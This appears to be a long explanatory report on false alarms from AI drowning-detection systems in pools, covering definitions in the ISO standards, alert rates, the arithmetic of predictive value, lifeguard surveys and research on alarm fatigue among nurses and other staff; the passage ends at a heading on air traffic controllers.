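Any alert that matches one of these descriptions is a "true notification", whether or not the swimmer is in trouble. A child bobbing up and down for fun, someone practising breath-holding and a snorkeller looking at the bottom could all produce true notifications.

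Lynxight uses another definition in *How Many Alerts a Day Should an AI Pool System Send?*, counting an alert as noise only if an object or a shadow triggered it. If the alert is for a real person, Lynxight considers the system to be working as intended, even if the person turns out to be fine.

| What set off the alert | ISO 20380 | Draft ISO 20288 | Lynxight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow or dark tile | False | False | Noise |
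| A towel lying on the bottom | Correct | False | Noise |
| A swimmer holding their breath on the bottom for 30 seconds | Correct | True | Not noise |
| A swimmer resting at the wall, head above water | False | False | Not noise |

Because of these differences, readers cannot compare false-alarm figures without knowing which definition each one uses. All three definitions leave out people holding their breath, who are probably the hardest case for any software.

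Lynxight's view has some merit, because prolonged breath-holding can lead to a blackout and a lifeguard may be glad of an alert that gives them a chance to stop it. But a swimmer resting at the wall needs no help, and the lifeguard still has to look. Lynxight also sells the alerts, so it benefits from a definition under which few of them are false. To judge the burden on lifeguards, pool operators should count every alert that needed no action.

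### How many alerts does a pool get?

ISO 20380 allows each pool basin an average of up to five false alarms a day, measured over 30 days of public opening hours. One basin could therefore have 150 in that period, and a centre with three basins could have 15 a day, and still comply. The limit covers only normal use, which excludes activities such as aqua-aerobics, aqua-cycling and sessions with play structures. These could well cause more false alarms than lane swimming. ISO confirmed the standard without changes in May 2023.

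The draft of ISO 20288 sets a limit three times as high, at 15 false notifications a day for each basin, averaged over a month, once the supplier has finished setting up the system. In one clause, ISO applies the limit only to false notifications that lead to an unnecessary emergency response. On that reading, an alert that a lifeguard dismissed after a glance would not count. The wording may still change, since ISO put the draft to a vote of national standards bodies in February 2026.

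The proposal for the new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, helps to explain the higher limit. It describes systems that draw attention to a situation very early without setting off an unnecessary alarm. Fifteen quiet prompts a day may be easier to tolerate than 15 sirens, but a prompt on a smartwatch still takes a lifeguard's attention, and the draft does not require early notifications to be less intrusive than alarms.

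These figures are limits, so real pools may get far fewer false alerts. The vendor Lynxight reports an average of two to three alerts per pool per day across the sites it monitors, and three to four a day at the Ann Arbor YMCA in the United States. Its figures include both true and false alerts. If they are right, the average Lynxight pool would stay within the limit of five even if every alert were false. But the company doesn't report what share of alerts led to a rescue, or how much the number of alerts varies between pools. It says alerts increase with the number of bathers, so a busy leisure pool may get many more than the average.

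Operators' own logs would be better evidence. Pools that follow ISO 20380 should have them, because the standard requires a record of the last 30 days' alarms and requires the system to store the time, position and images of each detection. Few operators have published their logs. Logan City's totals work out at about one rescue for every 520 alerts, but they don't separate false alerts from nuisance alerts or include a daily rate.

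In 2024, Bäderland told guests in Hamburg that it would test nine cameras over two pools. Since it did not want a real accident, it would look at how many false alarms occurred in harmless situations and whether they came in clusters. The notice was published before the trial and contains no results, but the company has since begun equipping all its public indoor pools, so the number of false alarms was presumably tolerable.

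Dicker described reducing false alerts as the main way to improve accuracy during Ocuma's 2025 pilot at ten Dutch pools. The system recorded every alarm, and the company corrected the wrong ones where necessary and regularly retrained its software. Dicker says this makes false alerts less and less frequent, but gives no counts from before or after.

### What does a longer wait cost?

The simplest way to reduce nuisance alerts is to wait longer before sending one, because most people who lie on the bottom of a pool soon come up again. Suppose that on a busy day 20 swimmers lie still on the bottom for more than 10 seconds, six of them for more than 15 seconds and one for more than 30. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

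| Time without movement before an alert | Nuisance alerts that day | Extra delay in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 | None |
| 15 seconds | 6 | 5 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 20 seconds |

An unconscious swimmer stays down, so the system can still detect them at any of these settings, only later.

Waiting longer before raising an alert may not prevent the false alerts set off by a dark tile, for example, because the tile never moves. The supplier could exclude that part of the floor from detection, but then the system would miss a swimmer lying there.

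Systems that look for early distress may require a certain level of evidence, as well as a certain length of time, before they alert. Raising that threshold can make them miss swimmers in distress, because a swimmer whose movements never look alarming enough will not trigger an alert at all. Lynxight warns pool operators that turning down alerts to reduce noise can narrow the range of behaviours the system responds to.

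The standards differ on how long a system may wait before it raises an alert. ISO 20380 allows no more than 15 seconds and doesn't let pool staff change the setting. Of the four systems that ukactive tested, two used 10 seconds and two used 15. The German guideline allows up to 30 seconds, according to *Neue Regelwerke für Unterwassererkennungssysteme*, Eisele's 2018 presentation to a meeting organised by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The draft of ISO 20288 uses 30 seconds for a swimmer who sinks without a struggle, with a tolerance of five seconds in the test.

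The German guideline cites computing time, false alarms and the victim's prognosis as reasons for the longer time. According to Eisele, computing time matters because testers lay a person or dummy on the floor among moving swimmers, with the pool at 75% of its rated capacity.

The point about false alarms is sound, and the extra time allows the guideline's pass marks to be stricter than ISO's. The point about computing time has probably weakened since 2018 because hardware has improved.

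The claim about prognosis is the most doubtful. The timer starts only once the swimmer is lying still, and sinking can take more than a minute and a half. After the alert, the lifeguard still has to find the swimmer, reach them and bring them up. An extra 15 seconds may make no difference to someone who has just collapsed near the lifeguard's chair, but it adds to these other delays for someone who sank slowly in a far corner.

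Better measurements can reduce false alerts without making the software wait longer before it alerts. If the software can estimate depth, it can rule out a person standing with their head above water, and a second camera angle can show that a dark patch is only a reflection. Neither shows whether a child who has been still for ten seconds is about to push off from the bottom. Software could learn to use clues such as how the child went under, but these can mislead, because a swimmer who starts holding their breath as a game can black out.

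### How likely is an alert to be real?

Even a few false alerts a day far outnumber the real ones if drownings are rare. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, shows by how much. It gives the predictive value, which is the probability of an emergency (E) given an alert (A):

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) ÷ [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

Here P(A | E) is the detection rate, P(E) is the base rate, and P(A | not E) is the probability of an alert when there is no emergency. For a pool, it is easier to count events over a few years, which gives the same answer:

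Predictive value = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + alerts that needed no rescue)

The number of real alerts is the number of emergencies multiplied by the detection rate.

Reliable base rates for individual pools are hard to find, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose a pool opens 350 days a year, and once in five years a swimmer drowns without the lifeguard noticing. If the system detects 80% of such cases, which is the ISO pass mark, it would give an average of 0.8 real alerts in those 1,750 days. At five false alerts a day, it would also give 8,750 false ones. The predictive value, or the share of alerts that are real, would be 0.8 ÷ 8,750.8, about one in 11,000.

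The result depends heavily on what counts as an emergency. If the system is also meant to find tired or struggling swimmers, and one swimmer needs help in every 30 open days, far more alerts will be real:

| Alerts a day that need no rescue | One unnoticed drowning in five years | One swimmer needing help every 30 open days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 76 |
| 5 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 190 |
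| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 560 |

Logan City's figure of about one rescue per 520 alerts falls within the range in the right-hand column. This suggests that the calculation gives a realistic order of magnitude, but it doesn't confirm the assumptions, because a council's count of rescues may include swimmers who would have recovered without help.

The predictive value at a pool that just meets the ISO limit would be lower than the table suggests. The limit of five false alerts a day excludes alerts caused by breath-holders and sunken objects, which lifeguards also have to check. If these added three alerts a day, the predictive value for unnoticed drownings would fall from one in 11,000 to about one in 17,500.

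Detecting more drownings would hardly improve the odds that an alert is real. If the system detected every drowning instead of 80%, the predictive value with five false alerts a day would rise only to about one in 8,750. Cutting false alerts helps more, but for half of all alerts to show an unnoticed drowning, the pool could have only one false alert in about six years.

Removing all false alerts would require extraordinary accuracy. Ocuma assesses each swimmer ten times per second, so with an average of 30 swimmers in the water, it makes nearly 11 million assessments in a ten-hour day. Five false alerts a day would be only about one for every two million assessments. This comparison is rough because successive assessments of the same swimmer are not independent, but even rare errors add up over so many assessments.

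The same arithmetic explains why good results in academic papers don't carry over to a pool. In the review by Chepkorir and colleagues, 11 studies reported precision, another name for predictive value, with figures from 74% to 98%. Precision depends on the proportion of test clips that show a drowning. Suppose software is tested on 500 clips of drowning and 500 of ordinary swimming, and it detects 490 of the drownings and gives ten false alarms. Its precision is 98%. If only one clip in 100,000 showed a drowning, the same software would give about 2,000 false alarms for every drowning it detected.

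So even a good system's alerts will nearly always be wrong if lifeguards take them to mean that someone is drowning. The alerts can still be useful, because a check may take only seconds. If each takes ten seconds, the 8,750 false alerts in the example add up to about 24 hours of checking over five years, and the system has an 80% chance of detecting a drowning that the lifeguard had not noticed. Most people would accept that much checking for the chance to save a life, provided that the checks don't make lifeguards miss something else and that staff still respond quickly after thousands of false alerts.

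A lifeguard who answered a fifth of the alerts at this pool would check about 350 a year, or about 3,500 over ten years. More likely than not, none of those alerts would be for a drowning that the lifeguard hadn't already noticed.

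## What do lifeguards and pool operators say about the alerts?

Most lifeguards who have worked with a detection system say it gives too many false alarms, yet most would rather have one. The main evidence comes from a survey that ukactive ran for two weeks in September 2019, alongside its dummy tests. RLSS UK, the British lifesaving society, emailed the survey to its network of qualified lifeguards, and over 6,000 replied. Of these, 540 (8%) had worked at a pool with a detection system, and 70 of those 540 said a system had alerted them to a drowning casualty.

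Of all the respondents, 58% were 20 or younger. Just over half had less than two years' experience, and 15% had more than ten years'.

### What lifeguards think of the systems

ukactive asked the 540 users how far they agreed with seven statements. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Statement | Alerted to a casualty (70) | Not alerted to one (470) | All users (540) |
|---|---|---|---|
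| There are too many false alarms | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| I would rather work with a system | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| The screens are easy to monitor in my normal routine | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Alarms are easy to respond to while lifeguarding | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| I can respond quicker with a system | 53% | 37% | 40% |
| I don't concentrate so hard with a system | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| The technology is difficult to understand | 9% | 7% | 7% |

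The share of users who agreed that there were too many false alarms and the share who would rather work with a system add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of users must have agreed with both statements. A lifeguard may find most alerts a nuisance and still want the cameras in case they miss a swimmer. Lifeguards who didn't say they preferred a system weren't necessarily against it, since some may have had no preference.

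In their written comments, lifeguards said they liked having a view beneath the glare, help in crowded sessions and a signal that reached colleagues elsewhere in the building without a radio call. Several mentioned reassurance or peace of mind. These benefits match the difficulties reported by the whole sample, in which 96% said that glare from sunlight made the job harder and 92% said the same of a busy pool. Glare and crowds also cause problems for the cameras.

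Some complaints were more about faulty equipment than image analysis. One lifeguard said the system often froze and set off the evacuation alarm no matter how many times staff pressed cancel. Another said the reset button kept breaking. The survey statement about false alarms covers both false alerts that staff can dismiss with one tap and those that empty the building, which are much more of a burden.

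One user wrote that lifeguards become frustrated with the system and "assume it is always wrong". This attitude could lead to alert fatigue, although the user didn't say whether anyone responded more slowly. Another lifeguard, however, found that false alarms helped them stay focused on the pool. A third said that genuine alerts were rare and usually concerned swimmers whom staff had already seen or helped.

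The true share may be higher than the 17% who admitted to concentrating less, because few people like to say that they pay less attention to a job that lives depend on. People may also rely on a system without realising it. One respondent realised how much their team depended on the system only when it broke down for two weeks and the pool needed more lifeguards on every shift.

Lifeguards who had never used a system were also fairly positive. Of this group, 59% thought one would be extremely or very useful, and only 9% thought it would be of little or no use. They expected the same problems with distraction, false alarms and complacency that users described.

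### Lifeguards who had been alerted to a casualty

Of the 70 lifeguards whose system had alerted them to a casualty, 74% complained about false alarms, compared with 62% of other users. They were also more likely to say that they could respond faster with a system (53% compared with 37%). These percentages imply that at least a quarter of the 70 said both.

Each person answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether a real alert made lifeguards value the system more or become more willing to put up with false alerts. The share who would rather work with a system was also the same in both groups.

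A simpler explanation is that some lifeguards have had more exposure to the systems than others. Lifeguards who have used a system for five years, or who work at a busy pool, have had more chances to encounter both a real emergency and hundreds of false alarms. ukactive did not report how long the users had worked with a system or how many alerts they had received, so this explanation is untested.

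The type of system could also explain the pattern. A system with a low threshold would detect more casualties sooner but give more false alarms, so its users would be right on both counts. Alternatively, lifeguards may judge their speed by one dramatic rescue because it is easier to remember than the many times when an alert made no difference.

Chance may also have played a part. The gap in complaints about false alarms would have disappeared if about eight of the 70 had answered differently. By a standard statistical test, a gap that large would appear about one time in 20 between groups of this size that did not really differ. The evidence for the gap in perceived speed is stronger, because a gap that large would appear only about one time in 100. However, these are the two largest gaps from seven comparisons, and the largest gaps are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

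The figure of 70 is a count of lifeguards, not incidents, so several people on the same shift could have reported the same alert. Some of them probably reported alerts for swimmers who were struggling but would have recovered, because 13% would be a high share if only unnoticed drownings counted.

The result shows at least that staff can hear a real alert and still be annoyed by false ones, so a manager can't assume that one successful rescue will end the complaints.

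### Perceived speed and measured speed

ukactive did not measure how quickly anyone responded. The 40% who said that they could respond quicker were giving an opinion, and it is a hard thing for a lifeguard to judge. Lynxight's *Do smartwatch alerts really speed up lifeguard response* divides a rescue into detection, notification, entry into the water and extraction. The company, which sells such alerts, expects them to save time mainly in the first two phases. But a lifeguard who has just noticed a swimmer in trouble usually can't tell how long the swimmer had already been in trouble. They know how fast they ran, which is the part that an alert changes least.

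Lifeguards can believe in a routine and still fail to carry it out. In the same survey, 83% of users and 80% of non-users said that scanning their zone every ten seconds worked well. When Smith, Obine and colleagues later tested 25 working lifeguards, none could keep scanning the whole pool at that pace.

The wording of the statements may also have influenced the results. People tend to agree with statements they are given, and "too many false alarms" doesn't specify a number, so one lifeguard may object to two a day while another may tolerate ten. It is also unclear whether a child holding their breath counts as a false alarm, so the 64% can't be compared with the ISO standard's limit of five a day.

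Lifeguards chose whether to reply to the survey, for a chance to win one of two £100 vouchers, and those with strong feelings about the technology may have been keener to take part. But the survey was open to all lifeguards, and 92% of respondents had never used the technology, so most people probably weren't drawn to the survey by complaints about alerts.

The results are also seven years old. Many systems then relied on a monitor beside the pool, and one lifeguard complained of having to sit in one place to watch it. AngelEye already offered smartwatches, but ukactive did not separate the answers by system. A watch lets the lifeguard move around but doesn't by itself make the alerts more accurate, so the complaint about false alarms could well apply to newer systems too.

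### Focus groups and pool operators

ukactive also held two focus groups, each lasting between 45 minutes and an hour. They brought together lifeguards who worked with a detection system, lifeguards whose pools had only underwater cameras, and lifeguards with neither. Participants received a gift voucher.

Focus group participants generally liked the technology as a backup in case they missed something, but they found the false alarms distracting and said these reduced their trust in the system. The survey did not ask about trust. The rate of false alarms was on the researchers' list of topics, but their report gives neither that rate nor the number of participants. The focus groups therefore help to explain the complaints but can't show how common they are.

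Participants also described receiving alerts while working long hours in hot pool halls with short breaks. Moving to a new position around the pool helped them concentrate. In the survey, 93% said that regular breaks made the job easier, the highest share for any factor. Managers who want better responses to alerts may therefore benefit from improving the rota, which costs far less than new cameras.

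The pool operators gave three reasons for buying a system: to see the whole pool, including blind spots such as corners; to raise the standard of lifeguarding; and to review footage after an incident, partly for training. Some reasoned that a backup that didn't always work was better than none. That is true if the system doesn't take up the lifeguards' attention, but their complaints suggest that it does.

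Cost was by far the most common reason for not buying a system, especially among smaller and public operators. False alarms came second, and operators who already had a system worried about them as much as those who didn't. An unexpected benefit was that some pools had to improve their water quality before the cameras could work properly, which would also have helped lifeguards see.

ukactive gathered these views at meetings of its existing forums for operators and did not report how many shared each one. Four manufacturers sat on the project's advisory group, but the findings about false alarms hardly flatter the products. ukactive planned to write to manufacturers about the effect of false alarms on lifeguards and to ask for improvements.

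Avoiding false alarms is still one of the main things operators test for. Aquapark Fala, a water park in Łódź, Poland, is testing cameras after a seven-year-old boy got into trouble there in July 2026 and later died. Super Express' *Tragedia 7-latka w aquaparku. Nowy system ma szybciej ostrzegać ratowników* reports that staff are checking whether the software can distinguish people who are diving or swimming normally from those who need help. The emergency alarm will be very loud and sound throughout the hall, so bathers as well as lifeguards will notice any false alarms.

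### The WAVE headset study

*Evaluation of the WAVE Drowning Detection System* (Johnson and Lawson, 2022) examined a headset worn by swimmers in children's summer camp groups, in which a few lifeguards and staff watch many children. The WAVE headset measures how long a swimmer's face is underwater. After a set time, the lifeguards' bracelets vibrate, and if the swimmer still doesn't surface, an alarm sounds.

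The study was prospective and observational, meaning the researchers planned what to record in advance and then watched the system in use, without assigning some groups to swim with it and others without it. This design can show what staff think of a system, but not that the system made them faster.

Reecer (2023) summarised the results in Community Rec Magazine, which labelled the article "Supplier News". The pool always had between 40 and 60 children in it. Of the lifeguards and staff surveyed, 93% agreed that WAVE could help save someone's life, and 80% said that it made lifeguards more aware of how long swimmers were underwater. The second result is more informative because it describes a change in what lifeguards notice, while anyone who thinks the system could ever help would agree with the first statement.

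The alerts drew attention to children holding their breath or doing handstands. The sensor only times how long a face is underwater, so glare and dark tiles can't set it off, but staff still had to deal with children who were playing. Some of these alerts may have been useful warnings, given the risk of a blackout. Reecer doesn't say how many alerts there were or what share needed a rescue, so the burden on staff is unclear.

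WAVE's chief executive, Mark Caron, says that the system makes lifeguards more attentive. In another article in Community Rec Magazine, he claims that they treat it as a challenge to spot trouble before their bracelets go off. If so, the alerts would strengthen lifeguards' own watch rather than replace it. The effect is plausible, at least while the system is new, but WAVE sells the system and is relying on what customers have told it.

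Swimmers may change their behaviour too. Margaret Kaufer, who runs a summer programme in New York State that uses the headsets, told News 12 that children who had been very scared of the water became willing to go in. That confidence is welcome in a swimming lesson, but it also gives lifeguards weaker swimmers to watch.

### Lifeguards with smartwatches

We found no survey, interview study or trial from 2025 or 2026 that measures how lifeguards regard or respond to smartwatch alerts. The closest is a survey, announced in Royal Life Saving Australia's *Advancing Aquatic Safety*, on how pools could safely fit AI detection into their supervision. According to Royal Life Saving Queensland's *AI-enhanced drowning detection systems*, the form sent to pool staff in Queensland, the answers would help build an online course. The course has since opened, but we found no published results from the survey.

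More than 70 delegates joined a workshop on lifeguarding with AI at a world conference on drowning prevention in Perth in 2023. In a statement published in Royal Life Saving Australia's *Super-powering Lifeguards* (2023), they called for work on complacency among lifeguards and bathers and on the technology's psychological and social effects on lifeguards. The need for this work has grown since then, as more pools have given their lifeguards smartwatches.

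Royal Life Saving Australia is well placed to do this research, but it isn't neutral because it is Lynxight's partner. Its *Royal Life Saving Champions AI Aquatic Safety Technology with Lynxight* describes demonstrations of the system for pool operators and safety authorities. Dan Mulvey, Lynxight's general manager, also spoke at the Perth workshop. A partnership can give researchers access to alert records that outsiders never see, but readers would reasonably want an independent group to analyse them.

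In *Drownings are surging in Australia. AI can help*, an article for The Conversation, O'Shea, Weidemann and colleagues (2026) at Western Sydney University discuss trust. They argue that a system should explain how it reached an assessment and adapt when it makes errors, so that lifeguards work with it as partners. They base this on what psychologists know about attention and offer no data from lifeguards.

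The remaining accounts come from managers, who tend to speak publicly when a system has worked. After the rescue at Inglewood, a manager told ABC News that the alert had brought the lifeguard there a few seconds after another swimmer reached the man (*Swimming pool lifeguards given extra help by AI technology*). In Tennessee, the YMCA chose AngelEye because of how it performed in the pilot, according to Williamson Source's *YMCA Announces Safety, Drowning Detection Tool for Indoor Pools*, but the announcement includes no figures on alerts or response times. These managers may well be right about their systems, but there have been hardly any accounts since 2019 from their lifeguards, who answer the alerts on days when nobody needs rescuing.

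## Do frequent false alarms make people slower to respond?

Measurements from students in laboratories, hospital staff and air traffic controllers suggest that people often respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms are false. The effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm and on how busy they are. Lifeguards have complained about false alarms, but their complaints don't show whether anyone has become slower to respond.

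The term "alert fatigue" describes this pattern but doesn't explain its cause. The cause matters for pools because lifeguards work under some, but not all, of the conditions that slow down hospital staff.

### Three explanations for slow responses

Habituation is the simplest explanation for slower responses. People react less to a signal as it is repeated, just as those who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. In this account, the reaction depends on how many similar alarms a person has heard recently, whether or not they were true, and a break or a different sound should restore it.

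People with a learned discount notice the alarm, but experience has taught them that it is probably false, so they finish what they are doing first or don't respond. This is partly rational, since someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast has good reason not to leave the house each time. The discount depends on the share of alarms that are true rather than on the number of alarms, and it should weaken when something suggests that a particular alarm is real.

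Overload can slow responses even when every alarm is true, because a nurse who is helping one patient to breathe can't go to another. If overload is the cause, responses should slow down in busy periods and recover in quiet ones.

All three can affect the same person in the same shift, so they are hard to separate using a hospital's records of alarms and response times. Experiments make this easier because the researcher controls how many alarms are true and what else people have to do.

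### People answer fewer alarms when fewer are true

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) describe a "cry wolf phenomenon" in which people respond more slowly and less often after frequent false alarms. They trace the problem to fail-safe design, in which designers set thresholds very low so that a system misses as few critical events as possible. As a result, most of its alarms are false.

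The classic study is Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that combined coloured lights with warning sounds from aircraft cockpits. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

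*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same shares of true alarms, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often students responded, but only modestly.

Probability matching sounds like a sensible compromise, but simple arithmetic shows that it isn't. Let p be the share of alarms that are true and r the share that a person answers. If the person can't tell true alarms from false ones, then:

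Share of correct decisions = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

Someone who matches sets r equal to p. The table compares this with answering every alarm or none.

| True alarms | Correct if answering all | Correct if answering none | Correct if matching | True alarms ignored when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |

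Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true never beats the better of two simple rules, answering every alarm or answering none. When three-quarters of alarms are true, a person who matches ignores a quarter of the real emergencies for no gain.

The table treats both kinds of error as equally bad. At a pool they are not, because a needless check costs seconds and an ignored drowning can cost a life. If M is the cost of ignoring a true alarm and F the cost of answering a false one, answering is the better choice whenever:

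p > F ÷ (F + M)

At the pool in the earlier example, about one alert in 11,000 is for a drowning that the lifeguard hasn't noticed. Answering every alert is worthwhile if ignoring a drowning is more than about 11,000 times as bad as making a ten-second check, which it surely is. A lifeguard who matched their response rate to the frequency of these drownings would answer only about one alert in 11,000, and would almost certainly ignore the real one.

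### A way to check the alarm changes the result

The students in the 1995 experiment had to guess, but a lifeguard can check by looking at the water. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how being able to check affects the way people respond to alarms. In four experiments, 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant. A new container passed a control station about every ten seconds, and a red light warned that its contents might be faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the warnings were true. Participants also ordered chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic, and earned money for doing both tasks well.

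In the first experiment, participants could not check the warnings. By the second half, the group with 10% true warnings answered only about 16% of its warnings. Of the 35 people in the three groups where half or fewer of the warnings were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the warnings, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

This experiment also helps distinguish a learned discount from habituation. The simulated system detected 80% of faulty containers and gave a false warning for 40% of good ones. At these rates, the group with 10% true warnings would have received about 42 warnings per 100 containers, and the group with 90% true warnings about 73. The group that ignored the most warnings had therefore received the fewest, which is the opposite of what we would expect from habituation.

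In the second experiment, participants could check the container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the other task. Ignoring warnings almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of warnings were true, participants checked most of them and made the right decision about 98% of them. No one in that group ignored more than 90% of the warnings. When the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, the pattern hardly changed, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of the warnings.

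Adding a third task made people ignore warnings again. In the group where 10% of warnings were true, people ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. Overload and experience of false alarms thus seem to act together, with busy people saving time by skipping the alarms least likely to be real.

Manzey and colleagues also noticed that when 90% of warnings were true, many participants acted without checking and accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container. When 10% were true, few ignored warnings without checking, although the risk of letting a faulty container through was also one in ten and the penalty was identical. This suggests that people are reluctant to dismiss an alarm without checking it, which is encouraging for pools.

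The experiments differ from pool work in some ways that encourage checking. Checking always gave participants the right answer, whereas a lifeguard may look through glare and see nothing. Each test block lasted only about 13 minutes, so participants had little time to get bored. Even the least reliable system was right one time in ten.

### What alarms do to hospital staff

Hospital monitors track a patient's heart, breathing and blood pressure, and sound an alarm when a measurement goes outside set limits. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013, over 2.5 million in total. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

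Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, to 97% of alarms for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who responds faster to ventricular fibrillation alarms than to slow-heartbeat alarms may simply have learned which alarms are more likely to be real.

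One patient, whose heartbeat produced weak electrical signals in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms the nurses judged. A hospital's average may therefore not show that alarms hardly ever stop at a few beds. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. These figures exclude one patient whose implanted device dealt with each episode.

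Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure responses. They do describe a death that the American press reported in 2010. At a prestigious medical centre, several low-heart-rate alarms went off before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about alarm safety and named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, its term for incidents involving death or serious harm. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) notes that both the Commission and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue, and that a national safety goal followed in 2014. *Alarm-Related Workload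 in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) cites an FDA count of 566 alarm-related deaths.

These reports show that the danger is serious, but they are weak evidence about its cause. An alarm-related death may have happened because someone switched the alarm off or set it wrongly, not because staff had grown tired of alarms. Investigators also look at the cases that went badly, not the many alarms the same staff answered in time.

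### Nurses' response times

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly showed the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87% of the clinical alarms were not actionable, and on a general ward 99% were not.

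The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same child's monitor had given in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
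|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed across the whole range. On the ward, after 80 or more alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones slightly faster than in the other groups but left some for over an hour, although that group contained only 58 alarms. This looks more like nurses answering some alarms promptly and putting off others than like a general dulling of their reactions, which would be expected to slow all the responses.

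Bonafide and colleagues did not adjust for workload because the sample was too small. A nurse whose patient's monitor alarms constantly may have more to do, so overload could also explain the results. The nurse may also have just seen the child and know that a loose sensor is causing the alarms. The text message sent to the nurse's phone gave little help in telling alarms apart, because it contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

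A larger study by Bonafide's group weakened the case for a short-term effect. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours between 2014 and 2015. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses took about ten minutes on average to respond. This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no measurable effect on response time.

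Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists other factors that did matter: how long the nurse had been working, how serious the condition was and how many patients each nurse had. Tiredness and overload could both explain the link with working time, and the number of patients points to overload. The researchers also thought that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening, and that exposure over a long period may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. Both suggestions fit the idea that people learn to take alarms less seriously after years in which nearly all were harmless. They would then expect the next alarm to be harmless whether or not they had heard another 80 that day.

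### Recent hospital studies

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe clinical ones within 132 seconds.

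Johansson and colleagues estimated that 100 extra alarms in an hour would add less than one second to the typical response time for a severe alarm and about 21 seconds for a less severe one. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most important alarms and let the others wait. If they were simply getting used to beeping, they would respond more slowly to both kinds. However, severe alarms also have their own sound and must be confirmed at the bedside, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true, and they measured how long staff took to press a button confirming the alarm, which may differ from how long they took to help the patient.

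They also interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and assistant nurses. Some described colleagues who ignored alarms because they were busy with other tasks. One nurse cited the fable of the boy who cried wolf, saying that after so many alarms that turned out to be nothing, "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off". Staff in the same departments thus described both being too busy to respond and learning to take alarms less seriously. Several doubted that responses to severe alarms had got any worse.

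Two other recent papers are less useful for identifying the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, notes that alarms from several patients can go off at once, forcing nurses to choose between them. This overload would happen even if the monitors never gave a false alarm. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not have significantly higher alarm fatigue scores than those who worked fewer. If exposure alone caused fatigue, one would expect a difference. But the sample was small, the scores were self-reported, and nurses who find the alarms hardest to bear may already have cut their hours or left.

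### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

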